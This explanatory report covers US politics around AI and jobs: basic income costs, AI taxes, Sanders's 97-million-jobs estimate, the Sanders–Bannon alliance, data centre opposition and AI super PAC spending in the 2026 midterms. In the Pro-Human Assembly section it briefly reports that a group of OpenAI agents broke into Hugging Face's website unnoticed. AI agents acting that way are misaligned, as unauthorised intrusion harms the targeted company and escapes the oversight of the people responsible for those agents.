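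Yang left the race in February 2020 after winning less than 3% of the vote in New Hampshire. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) cites his campaign as a sign that fear of technological unemployment may move real voters less than survey experiments suggest. But conditions were very unfavorable to his message, since unemployment was about 3.5% and ChatGPT's release was almost three years away.

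### What $1,000 a month costs

Paying $1,000 a month to each of the roughly 250 million adults in the United States in 2020 would have cost $3 trillion a year, when the federal government was collecting about $3.5 trillion in total. Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income* cites a paper which found that payments of this size would mean nearly doubling federal tax revenues. That estimate fits the time of Yang's campaign better than the present. With revenues of about $5.2 trillion in 2025 and some 270 million adults, the payments would cost $3.2 trillion a year and taxes would have to rise by about 60%. Yang proposed a 10% value-added tax, which his campaign expected to raise $800 billion, about a quarter of the gross cost.

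The gross cost overstates the burden, because most people would both pay the tax and receive the payment. Someone who pays $12,000 more in tax and gets $12,000 back is no worse off, yet adds $12,000 to the total. The relevant figure is the net transfer from people who pay in more than they receive to those who gain, and its size depends on the tax.

Most of the money spent on a basic income would still go to people who had lost nothing. The Ohio insurer saves $2 million a year by replacing forty clerks, and paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $480,000, about a quarter of that saving. The clerk who earned $60,000 would recover most of her loss if she found another job at $45,000, but if she found none, the payment would replace only a fifth of her old salary.

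Savings from AI could not fund the payment for everyone until AI had replaced many workers. The insurer saves $50,000 for each clerk it replaces. If the government took all of that, it would need about 64 million such replacements, or roughly 40% of all American jobs, to raise $3.2 trillion. AI could also produce taxable wealth without replacing anyone, but a politician who promises to fund a full basic income with an AI tax in the next few years is relying on money that does not yet exist.

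### Taxes on AI and shares in AI companies

Politicians in 2026 mostly proposed smaller payments or other uses for the money. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a tax on tokens, the small units of text that language models process. Mallory McMorrow, a Democratic state senator in Michigan, wanted to tax commercial uses of AI to pay for apprenticeships, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*. Senator Ron Wyden was interested in taxing technology companies to fund wage security for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

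Like a tariff on chips, a token tax would save few jobs, but it would raise some money. If the tax added 50% to the $400,000 the insurer pays for software, it would bring in $200,000, or $5,000 per former clerk. It would also fall on a nurse who uses a model to write up her notes and keeps her job. Michel (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* that taxing AI would hurt the workers it is supposed to help.

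Economists who favour redistribution raise a different objection. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a theoretical survey, ranks the token tax as the least effective policy it considers for reducing inequality. If AI software becomes abundant, its share of the economy's income should fall, and a tax on it would miss the people who own whatever remains scarce. The survey finds that only "universal basic capital", which gives everyone assets instead of income, directly changes who owns wealth.

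Senator Bernie Sanders's plan goes furthest in that direction. The largest AI companies would pay a tax in newly issued shares until the public owned a 50% stake in them, worth an estimated $7 trillion, according to LPE Project's *What a tax on AI can teach the left*. If the fund paid out 4% of its value a year, each adult would get about $1,000 a year, the amount Yang proposed to pay every month. To match Yang's payments, the fund would have to sell its shares, and it would run out of money in a little over two years.

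Sanders's plan could also affect AI safety by giving the public a large say in how frontier developers are run. The public could use its votes to demand safety tests. But voters who had come to expect an annual cheque might not want anything to delay the next profitable model.

AI executives have made similar offers. Anthropic suggested sovereign wealth funds and taxes on computing power in October 2025. Mother Jones' *The Working Families Party Is Riding The Anti-AI Wave* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI produces. OpenAI also proposed a robot tax and a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had earlier championed UBI but now talks of "collective ownership". Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that the inequality he expects would morally justify heavier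 taxes, and that billionaires had a practical interest in supporting them.

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts that these offers will fail. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while strikers and rival populists were threatening something more radical. An AI company that sets the terms before jobs are lost is bargaining with people who have not yet organised. Once they organise, they can reject its offer or ask for much more. The essay predicts that they will demand bans on AI in whole sectors and a say over whether employers may automate.

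### Watching AI do one's own job

It is less clear than these proposals imply that fear of AI makes people want redistribution at all. Aina Gallego, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig tested this in *What if you see it?* (2025), a study of about 6,000 workers in Germany, Italy and the United States, in 98 occupations directly exposed to generative AI. Some of the workers watched a video in which ChatGPT did the main task that people in their line of work carry out most often. The viewers became more optimistic on average about what the technology would do, but a substantial share felt more threatened.

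Battiston and colleagues, summarising the study by Gallego and her co-authors, write that the video affected support for restrictive measures such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for classic redistribution. Gallego and her co-authors report in their abstract that threatened viewers increased their support for both regulation and redistribution, while optimistic viewers reduced theirs. Both accounts could be right if the two groups' shifts on redistribution cancelled out. The average effect across all viewers is the stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned the video but not people's reactions to it, and viewers who felt threatened may have differed from the others beforehand.

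An automation tax can appeal to people who have no interest in sharing wealth. A worker may want it simply because it makes machines more expensive. When a politician proposes to tax AI and give everyone the proceeds, voters whose jobs are threatened may support the tax but only tolerate the payments.

By contrast, when Golin and Rauh told American workers the probability of job loss in their occupation, the information changed the levels of taxation and handouts they preferred, mainly among workers who had underestimated the risk. It also made them more likely to say they would join a union, but no more likely to plan on retraining. One reason for the difference may be that a high probability of losing one's job is simply bad news, while a video of ChatGPT also shows workers a tool that could save them time.

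### Basic income in the polls and the states

Basic income divided the parties before generative AI existed. In a 2018 poll by Gallup and Northeastern University, 48% of Americans supported a basic income for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Support was 65% among Democrats but only 28% among Republicans, according to SciPol's *Gallup poll*. Because the payment would go only to these workers, some supporters may oppose giving money to everyone. Among supporters, 80% thought companies should pay higher taxes to fund it, but only 46% were willing to pay higher taxes themselves.

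More recent polls suggest that voters like the idea but prefer jobs:

- Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, found in July 2026 that 59% of voters would tax AI companies to fund a UBI. For job training or job creation, 74% would.
- In June 2026, 39.9% of Americans chose an AI dividend funded by taxes on AI companies and data centres from a list of policies, and 37.3% chose free retraining, according to Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026). The gap is within the margin of error.
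- Ramamurti, in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, reports a Blue Rose survey that asked 12,000 people to imagine machines doing almost all paid work. They preferred a government guarantee of a job to a UBI. People who had voted for both Joe Biden and Kamala Harris leaned toward UBI, while Trump voters, swing voters and non-voters preferred the guarantee.

Sharing ownership of AI divides people less. A plurality in the Blue Rose survey thought every citizen should own an equal share of AI systems, and even Trump voters preferred broad sharing to private ownership. Over two-thirds of Americans supported a stock plan like Sanders's in a poll described in *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* (Pearl, 2026).

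Some Democrats and their allies have also moved away from UBI. For the 2026 midterms, the Working Families Party, a progressive party that usually backs Democrats, offered a programme to place people in union jobs. In Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide, progressive poll shows*, Alex Jacquez of the liberal group Groundwork Collaborative dismissed UBI as an answer to AI.

Republican state governments have gone further and banned local schemes. Arkansas did so in 2023, and Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota followed in 2024. The Texas Supreme Court blocked Harris County from paying $500 a month to some of its poorer residents. These schemes gave money to limited numbers of people on low incomes and had little to do with AI. Conservatives usually object that money without conditions discourages work, and there is some evidence for this. In a trial that Altman helped to fund, low-income people who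 received $1,000 a month for three years worked slightly less than a comparison group, by a little over an hour a week.

### Job warnings as an influence operation

A conservative can oppose UBI and still believe that AI will take jobs. In February 2026 Wynton Hall, social media director of the conservative news site Breitbart, disputed the predicted job losses in an article that quotes David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump appointed as his adviser on AI. Hall and Sacks claim that warnings of mass job loss are exaggerated and serve to promote wealth redistribution, global governance of AI and the aims of donors linked to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good, and some of its richest supporters fund work on catastrophic risks from AI.

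Conservatives who make this argument want AI developers left alone. They blame someone for the fear of job loss, rather than for job loss itself as in the trade and immigration frames. The article is good evidence that conservatives argue this way, but its claims need checking against other sources.

Warnings of AI job loss are partly linked to redistribution. Sanders and Amodei both warn of job losses and want to tax AI companies. But many others who give the same warning want other policies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that lobbies for AI safety rules, recommended retraining, vocational schools, tax-advantaged savings accounts for education and better unemployment insurance, most of which a Republican governor could support.

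The warnings also do little to increase support for redistribution. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a study in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that put the arrival of transformative AI anywhere from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried about their jobs but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. In the three-country experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a politician's pessimistic statement about AI and jobs raised support for redistribution slightly, but an optimistic statement raised it by a similar amount.

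The connection to global governance is weaker still. Congress could pass Khanna's tax, Sanders's fund or Yang's payment without consulting any other country. The closest link is that companies might run their models abroad to avoid a token tax, which would give governments a reason to coordinate, as they have on corporate taxes.

### Who pays for the warnings

Some of the financial ties are real. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, one of the largest donors to work on AI safety, was also an early investor in Anthropic, whose chief executive has made the best-known forecast of job loss. Fortune (2025) describes a map by the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt that shows hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. She calls this network "top down" rather than grassroots. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that the network is "more fragmented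 and less sinister" than she and Sacks suggest. These organisations could share a donor and vocabulary without coordinating what they say.

Adelstein also pointed out that most people's fears about AI, such as cheating, bias and job loss, are not the ones the billionaires talk about. He is sympathetic to the movement, but this reply does not depend on trusting him. Donors who fund work on existential risk worry mainly about catastrophe. The money for basic income has come largely from other people in technology, such as Altman and Chris Hughes, another co-founder of Facebook. The layoff figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm, and Goldman Sachs, a bank, not from charities.

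Critics of the job-loss warnings also have money at stake. Sacks has made his career investing in technology companies, and AI executives and companies were spending heavily on the midterms to influence bills in Congress, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). If a financial interest were enough to disqualify an argument, it would disqualify both the warnings and the reassurance.

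### Whether the forecasts are exaggerated

The claim of exaggeration is the strongest part of the conservative case. Payroll records suggest that young people in occupations exposed to AI have fared worse, but AI has had little visible effect on total employment. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* reports that economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected unemployment of around 5%, and only 6% in 2030 even if AI advances rapidly. Amodei's forecast of 10% to 20% is much higher, but it runs to 2030, so it has not yet failed. The economists also disagreed widely about the long run. Assuming rapid progress, their forecasts for the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050 ranged from about 45% to 65%.

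A funder's motive can affect how strong a warning is as evidence, but it can't settle whether mass job loss is coming. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance of mass job loss, and then an expert predicts it. If the expert would make that prediction 90% of the time when job loss was coming and 30% of the time when it was not, the listener should raise the estimate to about 43%. If donors have made the expert so eager that he would also make it 80% of the time when job loss was not coming, the estimate should rise only to about 22%. A warning biased in this way is weak evidence of job loss, but it gives the listener no reason to go below 20%.

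An expert's motive matters most when listeners have only the expert's word to go on. The payroll study describes its data and methods, so other economists can look for mistakes whatever they think of its funders. A chief executive's forecast about 2030 gives them much less to check. Conservatives can reasonably discount it, but they should discount an investor's promise of new jobs for the same reason.

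### How safety gets caught up in it

Amodei warns of job losses, supports higher taxes, has investors from the effective altruism movement and wants independent safety tests, which makes it easy for conservatives to treat these as a single cause. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon transfers no money, and its value does not depend on how many people lose their jobs. But someone who has concluded that Amodei's job forecasts are a pretext for redistribution may assume that the safety tests are one too.

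President Trump has attacked AI's critics in similar terms. On 14 September 2026 he called concern about AI risks a "hoax" (Global News, 2026, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"*). He named Amodei while warning of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'*). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". His "globalist scheme" remark at the United Nations eight days later was about calls to regulate AI rather than warnings of job loss (Revell, 2026, *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*). The phrase resembles the Breitbart argument about global governance, but that does not show that Trump took it from there.

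Republican voters had not moved far toward his position. In the AP-NORC poll taken days after the speech, they were about as likely as Democrats to want AI kept under human control.

Many conservatives also reject all or much of the argument. According to Roytburg, Steve Bannon and Sanders are uniting against AI. Senator Josh Hawley is open to taxing AI companies, and Michel quotes Trump as wanting them to give "something back to the public". In his column *From Redcoats to Robots*, Turley (2026), a legal scholar popular with conservatives, treats layoffs caused by AI and robots as real and calls the change one of the republic's greatest challenges. The Western Journal's *AI-Driven Job Loss Is Coming* accepts the job losses and rejects UBI in its headline. Such views may appeal to some Trump supporters, since Blue Rose Research found that 41% of Trump voters thought the country was rigged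 for the elite, while 47% thought it was mostly fair.

In October 2026 Trump called people who resist AI "THE ENEMY". He also accused AI's critics of a globalist scheme. Kyrylenko (2026) defended them in *Trump Declares AI Holdouts “THE ENEMY” As Washington Targets Tech Critics*, objecting that technological ambitions do not override constitutional rights. Her article appeared in The New American, whose readers have long worried about globalist schemes. It is the magazine of the John Birch Society, which has campaigned against the United Nations since around 1960.

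## Opposition to large technology companies on the left and the right

Senator Bernie Sanders is a democratic socialist and Steve Bannon ran the last months of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, but they blame much the same people for what AI may do to workers. In an October 2025 press release, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, Sanders accused a "handful of oligarchs who have rigged our economy for decades", naming Elon Musk and Larry Ellison first. He published an article on Fox News the same morning, evidently hoping to reach conservatives too. Bannon also calls these men oligarchs.

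Blaming large technology companies for job losses appeals to both parties because the companies are American and the populist wings of both parties already distrusted them. The left had objected for years to Amazon's resistance to unions and to the market power of the largest companies. Many conservatives turned against the industry when Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump's accounts in January 2021. The Justice Department under Trump sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020, and it won the case under Joe Biden in 2024. A politician who blames Big Tech for job losses therefore doesn't have to persuade Republicans to accept redistribution or Democrats to accept visa cuts.

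The frame fits the Ohio clerk's case less well, because an insurance company laid her off and the developer only sold it the software. Having the courts break up the largest developers, the usual remedy for monopoly, could even hurt her. If competition then cut the price of claims software from $400,000 to $300,000, the insurer would save another $100,000 a year by replacing its forty clerks.

### How Sanders's staff reached 97 million jobs

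The left's best-known estimate is that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs, about six in ten, within ten years. It comes from *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), a report by Sanders's minority staff on the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, where he is the senior member on the Democratic side.

They started from a government database of the tasks people do in each occupation, which gave them 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, whether within ten years AI or other machines could do each task fully, partly, only with a human involved, or not at all. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. They then converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced, multiplied it by the number of people in the occupation in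 2023, and added up the results.

Suppose the database listed four core tasks and two supplemental tasks for claims clerks. The core tasks would carry eight points in total and the supplemental tasks two. If the model rated three core tasks as fully automatable and the other tasks as not automatable at all, clerks would score six out of ten. If the staff treated that score as the share of workers who lose their jobs, 24 of the insurer's 40 clerks would lose theirs. The report does not explain how the staff converted scores into job losses, so their formula may have been different.

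In early coverage, Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) called the report a "ChatGPT-based analysis", and the labour-law blog OnLabor described it as "completed by asking ChatGPT". A language model has no special information about the 2030s, and a different model might have rated the tasks differently. But inferring job losses from those ratings is a bigger weakness. If software can do 60% of a clerk's tasks, an insurer with 40 clerks might lay off 24 of them, or it might keep all 40 and settle claims faster. The Senate staff adapted their method from OpenAI researchers, who had estimated how many tasks language models could affect but had not forecast job losses.

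Employers also automate only when it is profitable, so an estimate that ignores cost will always be higher than one that includes it. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose research on automation and wages Sanders's staff cite, estimated in 2024 that AI could profitably take over only about 5% of tasks within ten years. His estimate leaves out robots and is based on what models could do at the time, so it may well prove too low.

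The total also seems to contain a counting error. The staff's figures imply that the country has about 3.9 million home health aides and another 3.9 million personal care aides, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts only about 4 million people in the two occupations combined. The staff apparently used the combined figure twice, which would inflate the total by a million jobs or more but hardly change the message.

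Sanders's staff warned that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and called their result "one potential future", but the title page gives the number without the warning. By September 2026, Sanders was using a looser figure. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told an audience AI could eliminate "tens of millions of jobs".

The staff's quotations from companies are more persuasive than the forecast, because they don't depend on a model of the future. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, told investors that a driverless truck meant "no workers compensation". A start-up called Artisan advertised its software with the slogan "stop hiring humans". But the staff overstated some of their evidence. Their summary quotes UnitedHealth, a health insurer, as expecting that "AI will direct over half of our calls". The full sentence, which appears later in the report, ends "to the best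 resource", so the software was going to route calls, not necessarily answer them. The staff also set Amazon's 27,000 layoffs beside its plans for AI, but Amazon announced those cuts between late 2022 and March 2023, before generative AI could have done much of those employees' work.

The report's remedies include a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, a robot tax and a doubling of union membership. Large companies would have to give workers at least 20% of their stock and 45% of the seats on their boards. Sanders had proposed the same percentages in 2019, during his second presidential campaign and three years before ChatGPT, so he was using AI as a new argument for a programme he already had.

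### The call for "AI populists"

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has urged his party to become "AI populists". He wants to tax AI companies to pay for a jobs programme, according to The New Republic, and he joined Sanders in September 2026 in proposing a ban on superintelligence.

Casar complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines Humans Cannot Control'* (2026). The comparison is a good argument for safety tests but not for a jobs programme, since health inspectors check whether a food truck is safe, not whether it will put other cooks out of work. Casar can still campaign on both issues together because he blames the same companies for safety risks and job losses.

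Ravi Mangla, a spokesman for the Working Families Party, told The New Republic that the issue was a "political layup" that neither party was taking. Democrats have some reason to hesitate, since many represent places that want data centres, and a candidate who attacks AI companies may face opposition from the companies' super PACs. Sanders has challenged AI chief executives to stop funding campaigns against candidates who want serious rules, as Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*.

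### Work, family and faith on the right

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, was attacking technology companies before he took up AI. His 2021 book, *The Tyranny of Big Tech*, was mostly about social media. He has also long argued that a job should let a worker support a family, so he counts a lost job as harm to the household and not only to its income. On this view, a basic income would replace some of a worker's lost pay but not the other things the job gave her.

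The appeal to family is more direct when it concerns children. In September 2025 Hawley chaired a Senate hearing at which parents described how their teenage children had confided in chatbots before killing themselves. The parents blame some of the same companies, though their complaint has nothing to do with employment.

The religious argument is about what AI developers are trying to build. Speaking to a conference of nationalist conservatives that same month, Hawley said the AI revolution was driven by transhumanism, which he called incompatible with American ideals. Transhumanists believe people should use technology to escape the limits of the human body and mind. To many Christians, that sounds like an attempt to improve on God's work. Bannon has criticized transhumanism for years, and his broadcast *War Room* has had a "transhumanism editor", Joe Allen.

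These arguments give conservatives who dislike regulation a reason to make an exception. They also lead to different remedies from the left's. Sanders presents a shorter working week as a gain for workers, but someone who considers work a duty may see shorter hours as part of the problem. A conservative whose main worry is a chatbot that befriends a lonely teenager could be satisfied with a child-safety law that does not address layoffs or frontier risk.

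### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

On 15 September 2026 Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly, a day-long meeting in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, organised it. Several hundred people came, according to Stan. In March the institute had issued 33 principles, including that humans must stay in charge of AI and that AI companies should answer for the harm they do. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026) lists clergy, bereaved parents and the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt among the participants.

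The event drew attention more because of safety concerns than because of layoffs. Three days earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for slower AI development. One of his reasons was that in July a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into the website of Hugging Face, another AI company, without anyone noticing (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*).

Sanders warned about lost jobs and also that AI might escape human control with "potentially catastrophic consequences". Bannon praised him for doing "a great job of summarizing the risk" and accused AI executives of wanting to "socialize all the risk with the American people" while keeping the gains. Their common ground is the complaint that companies would keep the profit while other people bear the loss, which applies equally to layoffs and to a disaster.

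They agree less about remedies. The table combines what they said at the Assembly with the staff report and their earlier public positions.

| Question | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| Power of AI companies | A few of the richest people make nearly all the decisions | Americans must not be "supplicants to the oligarchs" |
| Who should act | Congress | The president, by executive action |
| China | A treaty to pause advanced AI | No American chips or technology for China |
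| Skilled visas | Higher fees, because employers use the visas for cheap labour | Deport the visa holders |
| Taxes | Higher taxes on the rich, plus a robot tax | Higher taxes on the rich |
| Unions | More than double their membership | Supports a president who ended bargaining rights for a million federal workers |
| Federal agencies | A stronger labour board and more worker programmes | "Deconstruction of the administrative state", his phrase from 2017 |

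Bannon is closer to Sanders than to many Republicans in Congress on visas and taxes. He and Sanders disagree more seriously about China. Beijing is unlikely to sign an AI pause with a government that is trying to cut off its chip supply, unless it hopes to regain access in return. Bannon can answer that the United States would fall behind if China broke the agreement.

Bannon preferred executive action, arguing that Congress would take too long because the subject is complicated. That is plausible, but the president he wanted to act had called concern about AI risks a "hoax" the day before. An order restricting AI developers would also require officials who could inspect models and enforce the rules, and Bannon has spent years trying to shrink the agencies that employ such people.

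Stan reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, had been open to some rules but said on the day of the Assembly, "We cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI". With the House due to leave Washington that Thursday until after the elections, Shepard and Birnbaum saw little chance of any proposal passing that year.

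### Why data centres drew the anger

A company that wants to build a data centre usually needs permission from a local government, so residents have a meeting to attend and officials they can vote out. There is no public hearing when an insurer buys software. People who have no influence over language models can therefore still influence whether a data centre is built near them.

Higher electricity bills give them a reason to go. Suppose a utility spends $60 million a year on new lines and substations for a data centre and spreads the cost over a million households. Each household pays $5 more a month, whether or not anyone in it uses AI. Demand from data centres can also raise the price of power itself. PJM, which runs the grid in Ohio and all or part of twelve other states, pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price it pays rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the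 year beginning in June 2024 to about $270 for the following year, and PJM's independent monitor attributed most of the increase to data centres.

Regulators can reduce this burden on households. In 2025, Ohio's utility commission required new data centres in the state's largest utility area to pay for at least 85% of the power capacity they reserve, even if they use less. According to NPR, US House leaders scheduled a vote for the same week as the Assembly on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to protect households from data centres' energy costs.

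The effects on water and land depend more on the site. A large data centre that cools its computers by evaporation can use millions of gallons of water on a hot day, which matters much more in a dry county than beside Lake Erie. Closed cooling systems need far less water but often more electricity. The buildings can also take up hundreds of acres, often farmland, and neighbours complain about noise from fans and generators.

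These objections make it easier to campaign on job loss, even though none of them is about jobs. A candidate can tell the clerk that the companies whose software replaced her are also raising her electricity bill. But the data centre near her home probably doesn't run the software used by the insurer that employed her, and if her county blocked its construction, the insurer would still run its software elsewhere.

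Bannon has sided with progressives on data centres despite their differences over immigration, and regards the matter as the "defining issue" of the future, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers*. Local building projects suit such an alliance because neighbours can vote against a permit for different reasons.

### The proposed pause on construction

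Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, have proposed pausing the construction of new data centres nationwide until federal safeguards are in place. In the Working Families Power survey of working-class voters, the group they most want to reach, 60% favoured a pause to study the effects of data centres, The New Republic reports.

Other measures had more support in that survey. At least 80% wanted the government to help retrain people who lose jobs to AI, and large majorities wanted companies to give notice before replacing workers and to help pay for the retraining. The survey also found that 73% agreed that AI "should work for working people, not just make billionaires richer", though few people would probably disagree with that statement. The pollsters oversampled swing districts, and the group that paid for the survey works with a party that campaigns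 on these issues. Even so, The New Republic, which is sympathetic to that party, concluded that working-class Americans do not want to halt AI innovation. Support for studying data centres is therefore weak evidence of support for stopping AI.

A pause on building data centres would affect construction workers first. A large data centre can employ more than a thousand electricians, pipefitters and other builders for a year or two, in jobs that language models can't do. Once it opens, it may need only a hundred or so permanent staff. So the pause would take existing work from builders to protect office workers who may or may not lose their jobs.

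Local governments would also lose revenue. Loudoun County, Virginia, has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. They supply about a third of its local revenue, which has helped keep homeowners' taxes down. Other places may gain much less because they attracted the companies with tax breaks. A county can get a better deal by allowing data centres but refusing the tax breaks.

A pause on building data centres would be a poorly targeted safety measure. It would block a new data centre for hospital records, but a developer could still train a dangerous model in an existing one by diverting computing power it uses to serve customers. Developers could also build abroad. Supporters can point out that new models have generally needed more computing power than old ones, so a long pause would probably slow the most advanced developers and give Congress time to write safety rules. Companies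 that can't build would also have a reason to accept those rules. But if Congress wrote none, the models would be no safer when construction resumed.

A pause would not help the clerk much either. Like a tariff on chips, it would make computing more expensive, but probably not nearly enough for the insurer to rehire her.

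## How the 2026 midterm campaigns used AI job fears

Candidates attacked technology companies in well over a hundred races in the 2026 midterm elections, but few made job loss their main complaint. Most blamed the companies for higher electricity bills or for buying influence in Washington. The two AI groups with the most money usually left AI out of their advertisements.

### The groups and their donors

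Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and national AI rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. A nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, runs advertisements about legislation and doesn't have to name its donors, as *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (Axios, 2025) explains.

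Leading the Future presents its programme as good for jobs. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto told reporters that the candidates it backs would pass a national framework that "creates jobs for American workers" (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026)).

Its main rival, Public First, wants stricter oversight of AI developers. It consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three linked super PACs: one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. The Democratic one is called Jobs and Democracy PAC, although the network's main cause is AI safety. By the end of June 2026, the nonprofit said it had raised $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own to the bipartisan super PAC. Employees of Anthropic,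 Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Some OpenAI staff were therefore funding a rival to their company president's network.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred Public First from spending the company's gift on elections. The condition probably made little difference, because if Anthropic pays for a group's lobbying, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

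Two smaller groups tried to make AI itself an election issue. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger AI regulation, targeted candidates of both parties. Tomorrow Together, which supports Democrats, bought $2.5 million of advertisements against the Republican senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). In the last week of October, it announced another $4 million for four House districts (Curi, 2026, *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races*).

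### What the published totals cover

The largest published total for political spending by the cryptocurrency and AI industries is $250 million, from Molly White, a writer who tracks both. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, attributes $170 million to crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI. Other totals are smaller because they leave out one industry, one network or one stage of the election.

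| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | White | Crypto and AI super PACs, primaries and general election |
| $79 million | White's tracker, cited by Stan | AI super PACs only, in 68 House and Senate seats |
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only |
| About $10 million | Stan | Leading the Future, general election only |

The two networks spent $21.3 million, two-fifths of their primary spending, on a single candidate for Congress, Alex Bores of New York. By late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still reported $34 million in cash, according to the Intercept's figures in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

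Sledge suggests that the industry held back because its leaders had noticed how unpopular AI had become. That is plausible, but the groups also had a reason to prefer safe seats in any year. Giving a modest sum to a candidate who is certain to win can earn some goodwill from a future member of Congress, and improves the group's record of picking winners. By White's count, the crypto network Fairshake, whose methods the AI groups copied, backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

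### Advertisements that left AI out

Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that Leading the Future and Public First spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but that their television and digital advertisements mostly avoided the subject of AI. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* and found that the industry's groups appealed to both supporters and opponents of MAGA, Trump's political movement. In Utah, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, praised the House candidate Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA". Another advertisement, in Texas, called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior".

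This makes sense if the aim is to elect friendly legislators. Voters don't need to know who paid for an advertisement or what the donors want, as long as the candidate does. A group can therefore use whatever message works best in the district, and its advertisements reveal more about what local voters respond to than about its own programme. Both networks evidently thought that party loyalty would win more votes than anything they could say about AI, even though Public First's position on AI is the more popular one.

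It also means that a victory for one of their candidates is not an endorsement of the candidate's AI policy. A Utah Democrat who voted for McAdams because he opposed Trump may not have known that an AI super PAC supported him.

### Bills, billionaires and jobs

Democrats were much more willing than Republicans to attack the industry by name. *The AI Election* (2026), a report by Tech Oversight, which campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies, found such messages from 125 Democratic and 28 Republican campaigns between July and the end of October, across 136 races for Congress or governor. The group reports that Democrats and their allies ran only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024, and cites estimates that campaigns spent $60 million on the subject in the 2026 cycle.

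The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption. The examples below include candidates' own messages and two statements by advocacy groups.

| Frame | Who used it | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Bills | Mary Peltola, Democrat, Alaska Senate | Alaskans' bills are rising because of Big Tech's data centres |
| Bills | David Crowley, Democrat, Wisconsin governor | "Make them pay", with "Big Tech" on the screen |
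| Billionaires | Opponents of Senator Pete Ricketts, Nebraska | He supported tax giveaways to Meta and Mark Zuckerberg |
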